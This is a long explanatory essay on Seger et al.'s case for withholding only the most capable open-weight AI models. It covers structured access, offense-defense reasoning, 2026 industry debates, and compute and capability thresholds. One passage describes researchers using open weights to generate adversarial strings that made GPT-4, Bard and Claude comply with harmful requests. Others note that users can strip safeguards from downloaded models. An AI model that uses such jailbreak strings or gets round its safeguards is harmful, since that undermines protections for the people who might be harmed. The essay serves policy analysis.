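# Restricting only the most capable AI models: Seger et al.'s case and the objections about thresholds and diffusion

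## What Seger et al. propose and which models it covers

The debate over open release is about whether developers of powerful AI models should let anyone download them. Some do, while others keep their models on their own servers and sell access. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, September 2023) takes a middle position, arguing that developers should hold back a small class of highly capable models, at least at first, and keep releasing most of the rest. Many of the paper's more than twenty authors, including lead author Elizabeth Seger, then worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. Critics have since objected that nobody can say where the dangerous class begins, and that the capabilities in question spread whatever any one developer does.

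### Weights, open release and structured access

A foundation model is a large AI model with general abilities that people can adapt to many tasks. By 2023, companies were using one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4, in language lessons, fraud detection and customer support. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numerical values that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run and change the model. Seger and colleagues estimate that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest version of Llama 2, its 2023 language model, while the hardware to run a copy rents for about $4 an hour.

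An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Seger et al. call such models "open-source", though they know the term is loose. Open-source software has a licence that meets ten criteria, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that downloadable AI models such as Llama 2 can have licences that do not. Seger et al. deliberately set licences aside, since licence terms will not stop somebody intent on serious harm.

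The main alternative to releasing a model for download is structured access, which *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes as a controlled interaction between a model and its user. The developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a web page or a programming interface (API). Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to get around the use controls. Shevlane compares this with laboratories that screen orders for DNA and print it for customers, so that customers get the DNA but not the machine that prints it.

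Shevlane thinks a developer can't make a model safe to publish by leaving out the dangerous part, because no level of practical know-how is enough for good uses but too little for harmful ones. Microsoft researchers tried something similar with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model without the final piece of code that produces text. Users could then either get no text at all or find a substitute for the code online and use the full chatbot.

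Release is also final. A developer who runs a service can change the rules, block a user or withdraw a capability, but can't do any of this to copies on other people's machines. Seger later called this point overstated in a 2024 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, because hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which puts it out of most people's reach. Takedowns help against casual abuse but do little against a determined group with a saved copy, which is the kind of group the proposal is about.

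### The quarrel over Llama 2

Meta had already provided real examples of this by the time the paper appeared. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers, case by case. About a week later someone leaked them, and Guzman (2023) reported in *Fortune* that anyone could now download the model, tamper with it and deploy it as they wished. In July Meta released Llama 2 to the public, free even for most commercial use, though Robison (2023) reported in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough* that the licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

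Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, played down the danger and called current language models "quite stupid", according to Taylor (2023) in *Fortune*. But Meta's acceptable use rules could prove hard to enforce once the model was released, according to Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023). Protesters gathered outside Meta's offices.

CSET quotes the GovAI paper's abstract under the heading of opposition to open models, and contrasts it with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who calls the benefits of open platforms "overwhelming". CSET itself warns that the two camps are an oversimplification, and the label fits the paper badly. Seger and colleagues write that sharing models, including open release, "remains a valuable practice in most cases". They also note on the first page that, in so large a group, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Seger said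 "That includes me" when Daniel Filan raised this in November 2023 on AXRP, his podcast about existential risk from AI.

### The argument

The authors name three considerations behind their concern. One of them contains two claims that can fail separately, so the structure is easier to see as four premises:

1. Some foundation models likely to appear soon may make extreme harm possible, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society.
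2. Open release takes away the developer's safeguards and any view of how people use the model, and nobody can reverse it.
3. For such models, openness helps attackers, relative to defenders, more than it does for ordinary software.
4. Other ways of sharing a model deliver part of the benefit of openness at less risk.

They conclude that developers should not open a highly capable model, at least not initially, when the risks outweigh the benefits.

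The claim about extreme harm is a forecast. Seger and colleagues are concerned that models could help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and influence operations far more effective than today's. They cite a definition of extreme harm that starts at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They acknowledge that the evidence in 2023 was thin. After biosecurity experts tested Anthropic's model Claude, the company judged the help Claude could give a bad actor "likely small today" but thought this might change within two or three years.

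Seger et al. are firmer about safeguards, arguing that people who hold a model's weights can remove the protections its developer built in. A developer who runs the model as a service can at least watch for misuse and cut off the user. Even well-meaning people who build an open model into their products can spread its flaws. They also have less reason to install a fix than users of ordinary software, because a safety fix usually makes the model do less.

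Seger et al. suggest alternatives to open release: release in stages, with time to study how people use each version; downloads for vetted researchers; special research interfaces; and outside audits. They claim only that these would provide some of the same benefits. Seger conceded to Filan that these alternatives take more money, organisation and cooperation than publishing the weights.

### Whether openness favours attack or defence

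Experience with software speaks against the authors here, since publishing code, and the flaws in it, has often helped defenders more than attackers. To judge whether the lesson carries over to AI, they borrow a framework from Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. That paper came out of an earlier dispute, over OpenAI's decision in 2019 to release its language model GPT-2 in stages. Five factors decide which side a publication helps:

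- **Counterfactual possession.** Would attackers or defenders have obtained the knowledge anyway? If so, publication changes little.
- **Absorption and application capacity.** Can they understand the material and put it to use?
- **Resources for finding solutions.** How many more people will work on defences because of the publication?
- **Availability of effective solutions.** Does a good fix exist, and how hard is it to make?
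- **Cost of propagating solutions.** How difficult is it to get the fix to everyone who needs it?

Publishing a typical software flaw does well on these tests. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, programmers can often remove it with a patch within weeks, and automatic updates install the patch everywhere. In contrast, when a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems for buildings in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Shevlane and Dafoe think the harms from AI are often similarly hard to fix. For example, criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no patch can remove. Under the framework, the people who gain most from a publication are those who can use the knowledge but could not produce it themselves. With published weights, that includes anyone who could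 run a model but could never afford to train one.

Shevlane and Dafoe "tentatively argue" that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. Seger and colleagues apply this argument to increasingly capable and complex models. They add that researchers poorly understand how advanced models work internally, that fixes tend to be partial, and that people with downloaded copies may never install them. Seger and colleagues also call their conclusion "tentative", because the balance varies with the model, the application and which components the developer releases.

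Without that qualifier, they assert only that open AI favours attackers, relative to defenders, more than open software does. A technology can be worse than software in this way and still help defenders on balance, so the comparison alone cannot show that any particular release is a mistake. Shevlane and Dafoe also leave every benefit other than security out of their framework, so even a clear loss of security would not settle whether to publish.

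Filan challenged Seger with the case of KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go. Researchers had found easy ways to beat it, its developers wrote patches, and the researchers tested whether the patches held. Seger considered this a huge benefit of openness but replied that the largest and most complex models are harder to repair. However, the researchers' method only required playing against the program many times, without access to its weights. Keeping weights private therefore protects a model less than one might hope, and open weights are less necessary for finding faults than their defenders often suppose.

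### Which models, and for how long

Seger and colleagues define a highly capable foundation model as one that performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often at least as well as a human. Of these models, they propose withholding only those whose risks outweigh the benefits of release. They do not cover narrow tools, though they urge similar care with, for instance, drug-discovery software that could be used to design toxins.

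Seger et al. explain in footnote 6 that they avoid the word "frontier" because it refers to the cutting edge of AI development, which moves forward with research. Some dangerous systems "will sit behind the frontier of AI capability" as a result, and they say developers should be cautious about releasing those too.

Seger et al. state in footnote 30 that they do not claim existing models are already too risky, and that they make no prediction about the next generation. This seems to conflict with the body of the paper, where they call it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose specific extreme risks. The statements are compatible if one reads the assumption as a precaution, which does not require predicting that the next generation will be that capable. Critics who think the paper declared Llama 2 too dangerous to release have misread it.

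The restriction is also temporary in principle, though Seger et al. give no timetable. A model too risky to open-source today may become safe to open-source once society is more resilient and safety methods have improved.

The proposal assumes that some models are too dangerous to release to the public but still safe enough for a company to build. Filan asked Seger whether such models exist. She replied that a coordinated halt to development is politically unlikely, and that it is easier to keep people safe if the most dangerous systems do not spread widely. That is a reason to restrict the release of such models if companies are going to build them anyway, but it does not show that companies should build them.

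The paper ends with five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should accept that opening certain highly capable models will carry too much risk, at least initially.
2. Developers should base release decisions on rigorous risk assessments, which must also consider how others might modify the model for misuse.
3. Developers should consider alternatives that serve the same goals with less risk, such as staged release, access for researchers and auditors, and democratic oversight.
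4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should together write fine-grained standards for when to release which components of a model.
5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough, through liability law, licensing or fines.

None of the five recommendations sets a numerical threshold, such as an amount of computation or a test score. Seger et al. list examples of worrying capabilities, such as material help with biological weapons, but leave how much help is too much to be settled in later standards. They summarize their approach as "make open-source decisions with care".

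Under Seger et al.'s test, a developer may release even a frontier model if the benefits outweigh the risks. A dangerous model stays restricted after newer ones overtake it, because the danger depends on what the model can do and not on its rank, so the paper implies a fixed threshold. The popular version of the proposal, "restrict only frontier models", implies restricting every frontier model and lifting the restrictions on each one when it is overtaken.

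Seger is partly responsible for the slogan. "Basically what we're talking about is frontier AI systems," she told Filan, before giving the footnote's reason for avoiding the term. She described the paper as "very pro-open source in the vast majority of cases" and was happy for developers to "open-source away" below the threshold of catastrophic risk. In the later interview with Hear This Idea, she connected the frontier with that threshold. If open release becomes dangerous above some level of capability, closed frontier models will reach that level first, and the same question will arise for open models when they reach it later.

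She also told Filan that in workshops with people from both extremes of the debate, every group had come to agree that a model may one day be too risky to release openly. She later said that they still disagree about when that will happen and what level of capability would mark that point.

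## What is lost if only the most capable models are withheld

People often defend the proposal by arguing that little is lost when only the most capable models are withheld, because most benefits of openness come from models behind the frontier. Seger and colleagues never put it that way. The argument is a reconstruction from the fourth section of their paper, where they go through the benefits of openness and suggest other ways to get each one. A benefit can survive the restriction if it doesn't require the weights of a top model, or if a substitute gives people enough of what they wanted from those weights.

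### Outside evaluation and new applications

When a model is open, far more people can look for its faults than any one company employs. Seger and colleagues think outsiders can find many simple faults, such as a login error or a leak of user data, through the developer's service, though fewer than they would with full access. Large models also have abilities that nobody planned, and these are harder to find. Users discover some of them months after release, and others appear only after someone fine-tunes the model, meaning trains it further on new examples. Developers can offer fine-tuning through an API, but they may limit it to protect their business or prevent misuse.

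The substitutes for openly releasing a model's weights are audits, staged release, research APIs with looser limits, and downloads for vetted evaluators. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release, largely by prompting it, which does not require the weights. Developers can also pay members of the public who report safety failures. When OpenAI offered $20,000 in prizes for such reports on ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions, but few contained anything its own testers had missed. The testers may have already found most of the problems, or people with only a chat window may have been unable to find more. Seger and colleagues say it is still unclear how much an API hampers this kind of work. They also worry that developers who choose their own auditors will choose friendly ones.

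Seger told Filan that outside evaluation "probably benefits the most from open-sourcing". This is a problem for the claim that little is lost by withholding only the most capable models, because those models most need checking.

Withholding the most capable models could also hold back new applications. Seger and colleagues distinguish progress in applications, safety and capability, and they think applications gain most from openness. A company with the weights can adapt a model to its own purpose and test it inside the finished product as often as it likes. As substitutes, they propose plug-ins and vetted downloads. Plug-ins connect a closed model to other services, and the developer or an auditor could review them first. For downloads, a "know-your-customer" rule would require the developer to record who received a copy and for what purpose, and the developer would mark each copy with a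 fingerprint. Both arrangements let the developer decide who may build what. A start-up that hopes to compete with the developer has reason to dislike that, and Seger and colleagues themselves expect companies to favour partners who serve their market interests.

### Safety and capability research

Some kinds of safety research need a model's weights more than others. Researchers can often measure what a model can do just by sending it questions and reading the answers. Alignment research, which tries to make models follow human intentions, usually requires fine-tuning, and an API can hide facts that researchers need. Seger and colleagues mention a team that gave up comparing two OpenAI models because it could not find out whether they differed only in the training method under study.

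Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, so it needs nearly complete access to the model. Seger and colleagues nonetheless thought in 2023 that closed weights were not holding the field back, because its methods were not yet "computationally doable" on the largest models. Filan partly disagreed, saying that some interpretability researchers want to know what changes as models grow, which requires big models.

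The remark is now out of date. In mid-2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each reported finding millions of internal features, many of them matching recognisable concepts, in models they were then selling, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The methods did scale, but only people at the companies that held the weights could use them on those models. Lack of access therefore limits outside researchers more now than it did when the paper appeared.

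Outsiders can still learn a lot from smaller open models. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 to generate strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Seger and colleagues present this as a danger of openness, and it is, but the researchers also found a flaw in the leading closed models without having their weights.

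Some researchers need the largest models because they study abilities that appear only at large scale, and smaller models do not reliably show those abilities even after training on a larger model's outputs. Publishing the weights would help only some academic groups, since many could not afford to run such a model. Seger told Filan that other kinds of access could preserve "the vast majority" of the benefit to safety research, but her estimate assumes that companies grant the access. The paper warns of "independence by permissions", where outside academics do good work but only on the questions a developer permits, and suggests that an independent body should decide who gets access.

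Seger and colleagues expect the smallest loss in capability research, the work that pushes the frontier forward. Training a new foundation model cost $10 million to $100 million in computing in 2023, and they cite a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion within years. Open communities contribute ideas and teach newcomers, but they can't afford to train such models. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), writing that open weights let people use a model but don't make them a frontier lab. Seger and colleagues also doubt that faster progress is good unless its benefits grow faster than its harms.

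### Control over AI

Supporters of open release often say it democratises AI. Seger and colleagues separate four things this could mean: more people help develop AI, more people use it, more people share the profits, or more people have a say in how companies and governments handle it. They think openness helps development most and governance least. Even in development, the company that released the model also gains, because it can add outsiders' improvements to its own products and hire people who already know its tools.

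Seger et al.'s substitutes for open release are citizens' assemblies, oversight boards with members of the public, regulation by elected governments, and taxes or pledges that spread the profits. These could all give the public some influence over an AI company, but none gives a hospital or a small firm a model that nobody can take away, which is the main reason many supporters of openness want models released.

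In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic's closed models Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks after a dispute over a security flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. A customer with a downloaded model could have kept working. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said that open models only partly solve the concentration of power, because people still need computing power to train and run them, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Seger and colleagues agree, but this argument bears more on who can build models than on who can switch them off.

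### Adding up the cost

The paper measures none of these losses, but a simple formula can show what the "costs little" claim depends on. The formula below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

cost = sum over benefits of B × f × (1 − a)

B is the size of a benefit, f is the share of it that needs the weights of restricted models, and a is the part of that share that substitutes recover. The example counts outside evaluation as safety research. It omits capability research because people disagree about whether such research is a benefit.

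| Benefit | B | f | a | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New applications | 60 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Safety research | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Distributed control | 20 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | | | 19 |

With these values, the restriction removes 19 of the 100 units of benefit. Control accounts for the largest loss, although it is a third the size of applications, because the substitutes replace so little of it. If f for applications is 0.6 instead of 0.2, the loss there rises from 6 to 18 and the total to 31. Whether that is too much depends on how much harm the restriction prevents, which the formula doesn't include. The value of f will also change, since a fixed threshold covers more models as the frontier advances.

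### What people do with open models

The most useful evidence on f would be figures on the use of open models by size and capability. In August 2025 Ben Brooks, who had run public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, gave totals in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*. Developers had shared over 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

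So much experimentation goes on without the weights of the best closed models, which suggests a low f. But the totals cover whole families of models, and Brooks does not divide them by size. They also count a hobbyist's weekend project the same as a version that a hospital relies on. Nor can counting what people built on the available models show what they would have built on the unavailable ones. Brooks has no figures on which models safety researchers use.

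Some of the better evidence that little would be lost comes from people who oppose restrictions. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from the industry, says that open weights let organisations reserve frontier-scale capability "for genuine frontier problems" and run smaller, specialised models for everything else. Mike Masnick, who argues against restrictions in Techdirt (2026), likewise expects organisations to use frontier models for "really deep work" and open ones for much of the rest. If they are right, most everyday uses would survive a restriction on only the most capable models.

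Price is another reason to think little would be lost if only the most capable models were withheld. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), developers who want a model to download increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek, mainly because these are cheap. Any company with servers can offer an open model to customers, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing, whether the model is middling or top. But somebody has to release the middling model, and the institute complains that leading American labs keep even their older models closed. The claim that little would be lost assumes that companies will go on publishing what they are allowed to publish.

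### Brooks on dependence

When Brooks wrote in AI Frontiers, companies were already moving towards something like the popular version of the proposal. OpenAI released GPT-OSS, its first open language model in more than five years, partly because the model was behind the frontier, and launched the closed GPT-5 two days later. Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested it might keep future ones closed. Brooks calls this an "unspoken consensus" and warns that it leads to "digital feudalism", where everyone rents capable AI from a few companies.

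He thinks renters lose in three ways. They can't inspect a model for hidden faults before they rely on it. They can't adapt it freely to local needs, which they understand better than the developer. They have to trust the developer's promises about confidential data, whereas a firm that runs a model on its own machines never sends the data out.

Brooks's argument is conditional. "If frontier models are necessary for useful applications", he writes, then people need open models that are equally good. In the formula, this assumes a high f for applications. For a clinic that can do its work with last year's open model, his three complaints are reasons to keep that model open, and Seger and colleagues would agree. The complaints are a reason to open the top models only where nothing weaker will do. There may be many such cases, particularly if businesses come to depend on AI agents that do long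 and difficult jobs unaided, but Brooks does not try to show how many.

He also argues that governments should restrict a general technology only on confident evidence of harm, and he cites the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which found the effect of AI on the balance between cyber attackers and defenders unclear. He grants that an open model is easier to misuse than an otherwise identical closed one. If necessary, he would have governments require outside evaluations before release, so he is closer to Seger and colleagues than the word "feudalism" suggests. But he would have a developer release a model unless somebody can prove the danger, even when Seger and colleagues would hold it back because the risks seem to outweigh the benefits.

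### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, some officials in Washington were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other organisations published the letter in support of open weights. They argue, as Brooks does, that open models widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admit that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but say that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", because defenders need models as good as the attackers' and open weights let more people find and fix faults.

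Most of the signatories stand to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that run everybody's models, Meta and Mistral had built much of their AI reputation on open releases, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that would build on those releases. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies had signed by early August. Google and OpenAI had joined late, although both depend on closed models. The letter commits nobody to release anything, so they gave up little by signing.

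Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July it published a reply by Amodei, who said that the company had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would protect AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

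Amodei agrees with much of what the letter says about access and competition but disagrees with its claims about safety. He thinks wide access could well help attackers more than defenders, and biology worries him most. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. Masnick answers in Techdirt that Amodei gives little evidence for treating AI differently from other software, where openness has led people to fix flaws faster.

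The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. The letter's examples come from cybersecurity, where a defender with a good model may be able to find a vulnerability and fix it the same week. Fixing software doesn't help someone who needs a vaccine, and the letter does not mention biology. Amodei worries about biology but offers no test results, though he says testing should settle such questions.

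Anthropic also has an interest here, because it sells access to closed models, has never released an open one, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that even before the letter appeared, critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, were warning of regulatory capture. They meant that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

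### Whether mandatory testing amounts to a ban

Some critics did not believe Amodei's denial. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (2026), the software developer Xe Iaso argues that a company is asking for a ban if its demands would have the effect of one, whatever it says. Iaso's complaint is about both the price of tests and their results.

Masnick says in Techdirt that legally required tests can turn into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. Exempting less capable models would spare most small developers, but not a mid-sized company that trains a strong model and gives it away. Such a company has less revenue to pay for the tests than one that sells access.

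The complaint about results is more serious for open models. Suppose a closed model and an open one are equally good at breaking into computers. The closed one might pass because of its developer's safeguards, but testers would have to judge the open one without any, since users can remove them, so it could fail despite having the same abilities. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Amodei's statement leaves readers "to draw the obvious conclusion". By then the best open models would no longer be a public good by Amodei's definition.

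Amodei argues that nobody should decide in advance whether open models are riskier. His post for Anthropic mentions research with the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies", which may make open models safer. If that research fails, a strict test would eventually stop the release of the best open models, as Seger and colleagues intend. The critics would then be right about those models but still wrong about weaker ones, which nobody in this exchange proposes to withhold.

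Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what happens to a model that does badly in testing. Brooks would have the developer share the findings with a government institute and record its reasons for releasing the model or not. Amodei wants the tests to be mandatory but does not say in his reply what should happen if a model fails. Axios reports, however, that Anthropic has proposed a regulator, modelled on the one for aviation, to screen advanced models before release. The Manhattan Institute would use testing to get more models released. Under its plan, labs that want antitrust permission to cooperate on security would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation.

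## Where to draw the line

Any plan that uses tests to decide which models a developer may publish needs a way to tell dangerous models from harmless ones, and critics doubt that anyone has one. Withholding a few models does little harm only if those few are the dangerous ones. If the line is too low, people lose access to harmless models, and if it is too high, developers can publish dangerous models that nobody can recall. A good measure of danger would let regulators avoid most mistakes of both kinds, but with a bad one, they could reduce one kind only by making more of the other.

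Seger and colleagues concede that it is "hard to know" when models have reached the level at which extreme risks begin, and they leave it to later standards to draw the line. Governments and companies have since tried to draw it based mainly on how much computation was used to train a model or what the model can do in tests.

### Counting computation

A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about a thousand A100s running for a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. American rules have used 10^26, ten times as much.

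The number of operations used to train a model is easy to use as a threshold. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test, and the company that supplies the computers can check it without learning the developer's trade secrets. It rises with the cost of training, so a rule based on it spares most small firms. It also correlates with capability, because models trained with more computation generally predict text better, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable.

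But the amount of computation used to train a model is only loosely linked to its ability, and better training methods weaken that link further. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later. Part of that drop came from better chips, which do not change the number of operations. The rest came from more efficient algorithms, which let a developer match an earlier model's ability with fewer operations and so stay under a threshold that the earlier model would have crossed.

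Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has a similar effect. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability, but its training total doesn't include the computation used to train the stronger model. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, many models have also given better answers by computing for longer on each question. The training total doesn't include this computation either, and the users of an open model decide how much of it to use.

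People also disagree about which computation to count. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can help as much as increasing training computation five- to twentyfold. Under a recital in the EU's AI Act, the total should include fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to it. That reason is weaker now that developers put far more computation into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

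Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and they want regulators to use it only as a first filter. Developers of models above the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test for dangerous abilities, and the results would help determine what safeguards the model needs. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would therefore have to test it, but could still release it.

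Missing a dangerous model is more serious than flagging a harmless one, and an open release can't be undone, which is a reason to set the threshold lower for open models than for closed services. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. Regulators have reason to raise it if models above it turn out to be harmless, or if many small developers begin to cross it.

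### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The model's developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can also apply it to a model below the threshold.

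Developers of free and open-source models are normally exempt from some of the Act's other duties, mainly providing technical documentation for regulators and downstream companies. Under Article 53, they lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk, but they may still publish the weights if they meet the Act's duties. To enforce the Act, the Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though copies people have already saved would remain.

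President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in his first weeks back in office, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. Biden's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 applied the same threshold to exports of model weights, but exempted weights that developers had already published. The Trump administration dropped the framework that May. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold to decide which developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents.

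None of these rules bans open release above its threshold. They use compute roughly as Heim and Koessler recommend, so they offer little evidence on what would happen if a government used a threshold to keep weights closed.

### How many models a compute threshold would cover

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed these thresholds. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning project the world's total AI computation, estimate the share that will go into training released models, and divide that share among large and small models as it was divided from 2017 to 2023. They also try a relative threshold, which covers every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far.

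| Median forecast (90% range) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models so far above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models so far above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are running totals, whereas the last counts only one year's releases. Subtracting each year's total from the next makes them comparable. The median forecasts then imply about 34 new models above 10^26 in 2028, against 15 near the frontier. The fixed threshold still covers more models that year, but the difference is smaller than it looks in the table.

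Kumar and Manning checked their method against the real counts for 2020 to 2023, which all fell within its 90 per cent ranges. This is a weak check, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Their database also misses many less prominent models, so the medians are probably too low. On the other hand, the forecast includes closed models and models that European or American law would not cover. The forecast supports the claim that regulators' work will grow under a fixed threshold, but it does not show how many open models anyone would have to withhold.

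### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability threshold is closer to what people fear. Testers give a model tasks related to threats such as cyberattacks or biological weapons and see how much it can do. If the model succeeds, it has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to bring it out.

Open models add another difficulty because users can train them further. Seger and colleagues think that adding a dangerous ability is harder than removing a safety filter, since it takes suitable data, enough computing power and roughly the knowledge taught in a graduate machine learning course. Some attackers have all three, so testers who examine only the model the developer intends to publish may miss what others could make it do.

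OpenAI tried to address this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company describe how they trained versions of the larger gpt-oss model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as they could make them in biology and hacking. They then compared these versions with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and with leading open models from other companies.

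The retrained versions did worse than o3, which was below OpenAI's "High" capability level in both areas. In biology, that level means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The biology version did slightly better than existing open models, but on most tests at least one of those models scored about as well. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing gpt-oss.

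This test is close to the risk assessment that Seger and colleagues recommend, because it considers what others might do to the model. OpenAI also has better training tools than most attackers, which makes the test demanding. But attackers have more time, and they can use methods that did not exist in 2025. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although outside experts reviewed the method.

The comparison with o3 let OpenAI avoid the hardest part of the problem, which is finding exactly where "High" begins. A model weaker than one below that threshold is presumably below it too. This works only while a developer has a stronger model that it considers safe enough. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology as a precaution, so for an open model as good as GPT-5, the testers would have needed to judge the danger directly.

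### Fixed and moving lines

Even a perfect test would not settle what should happen to a dangerous model once better ones appear. Suppose capability comes in numbered levels and danger begins at level 5. The best closed model reaches level 5 today and gains one level a year. A fixed line keeps every model at level 5 or above closed. A twelve-month moving line lets developers publish any model up to the level the best closed model reached a year earlier.

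| Time | Best closed model | Highest level allowed under the fixed line | Highest level allowed under the moving line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| In one year | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| In two years | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| In three years | 8 | 4 | 7 |

Today the two rules have the same effect. A year later, the moving line no longer restricts level 5 models, even though they can do everything they could before. The fixed line still restricts them, along with every higher level reached since. Under the fixed line, people keep the level 4 models they already have, but the gap between these and the best closed models grows from one level to four in three years.

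In footnote 6 of their 2023 paper, Seger and colleagues commit to the fixed line, so their proposal restricts only frontier models at first. After three years, the example has four restricted levels, three of them behind the frontier. The cost term in the earlier formula may therefore not stay low, even if it is low today.

Seger and colleagues do allow the line to rise if society gets better at withstanding misuse. In the example, defenders might be ready for level 5 hacking within a year but need much longer to prepare for a new biological weapon. A twelve-month rule would allow the same time for both, and would lift the restriction on level 5 even if nobody had prepared.

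A threshold that moves with the frontier is easier to administer than a fixed one, because regulators need only compare each model with last year's best, and the number of models they must examine stays fairly steady. Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between the two depends partly on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier. Absolute scale matters more for the harms that worry Seger and colleagues.

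### Several thresholds and a safety margin

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report that experts generally wanted several types of threshold, each for a different purpose, such as deciding which models need more scrutiny or which ones a developer may deploy. Respondents also agreed that neither companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone, and that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. The researchers invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part.

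Respondents disagreed about much of the rest. Some valued compute thresholds because outsiders can check them, while others thought that developers could game them and that they would soon be useless. Respondents did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold or how many tiers to have, and some doubted that thresholds suit AI at all. Schuett and colleagues did not ask directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and they admit that their questions may have suggested that thresholds are. The results are therefore better evidence of how experts would design thresholds than of whether thresholds work.

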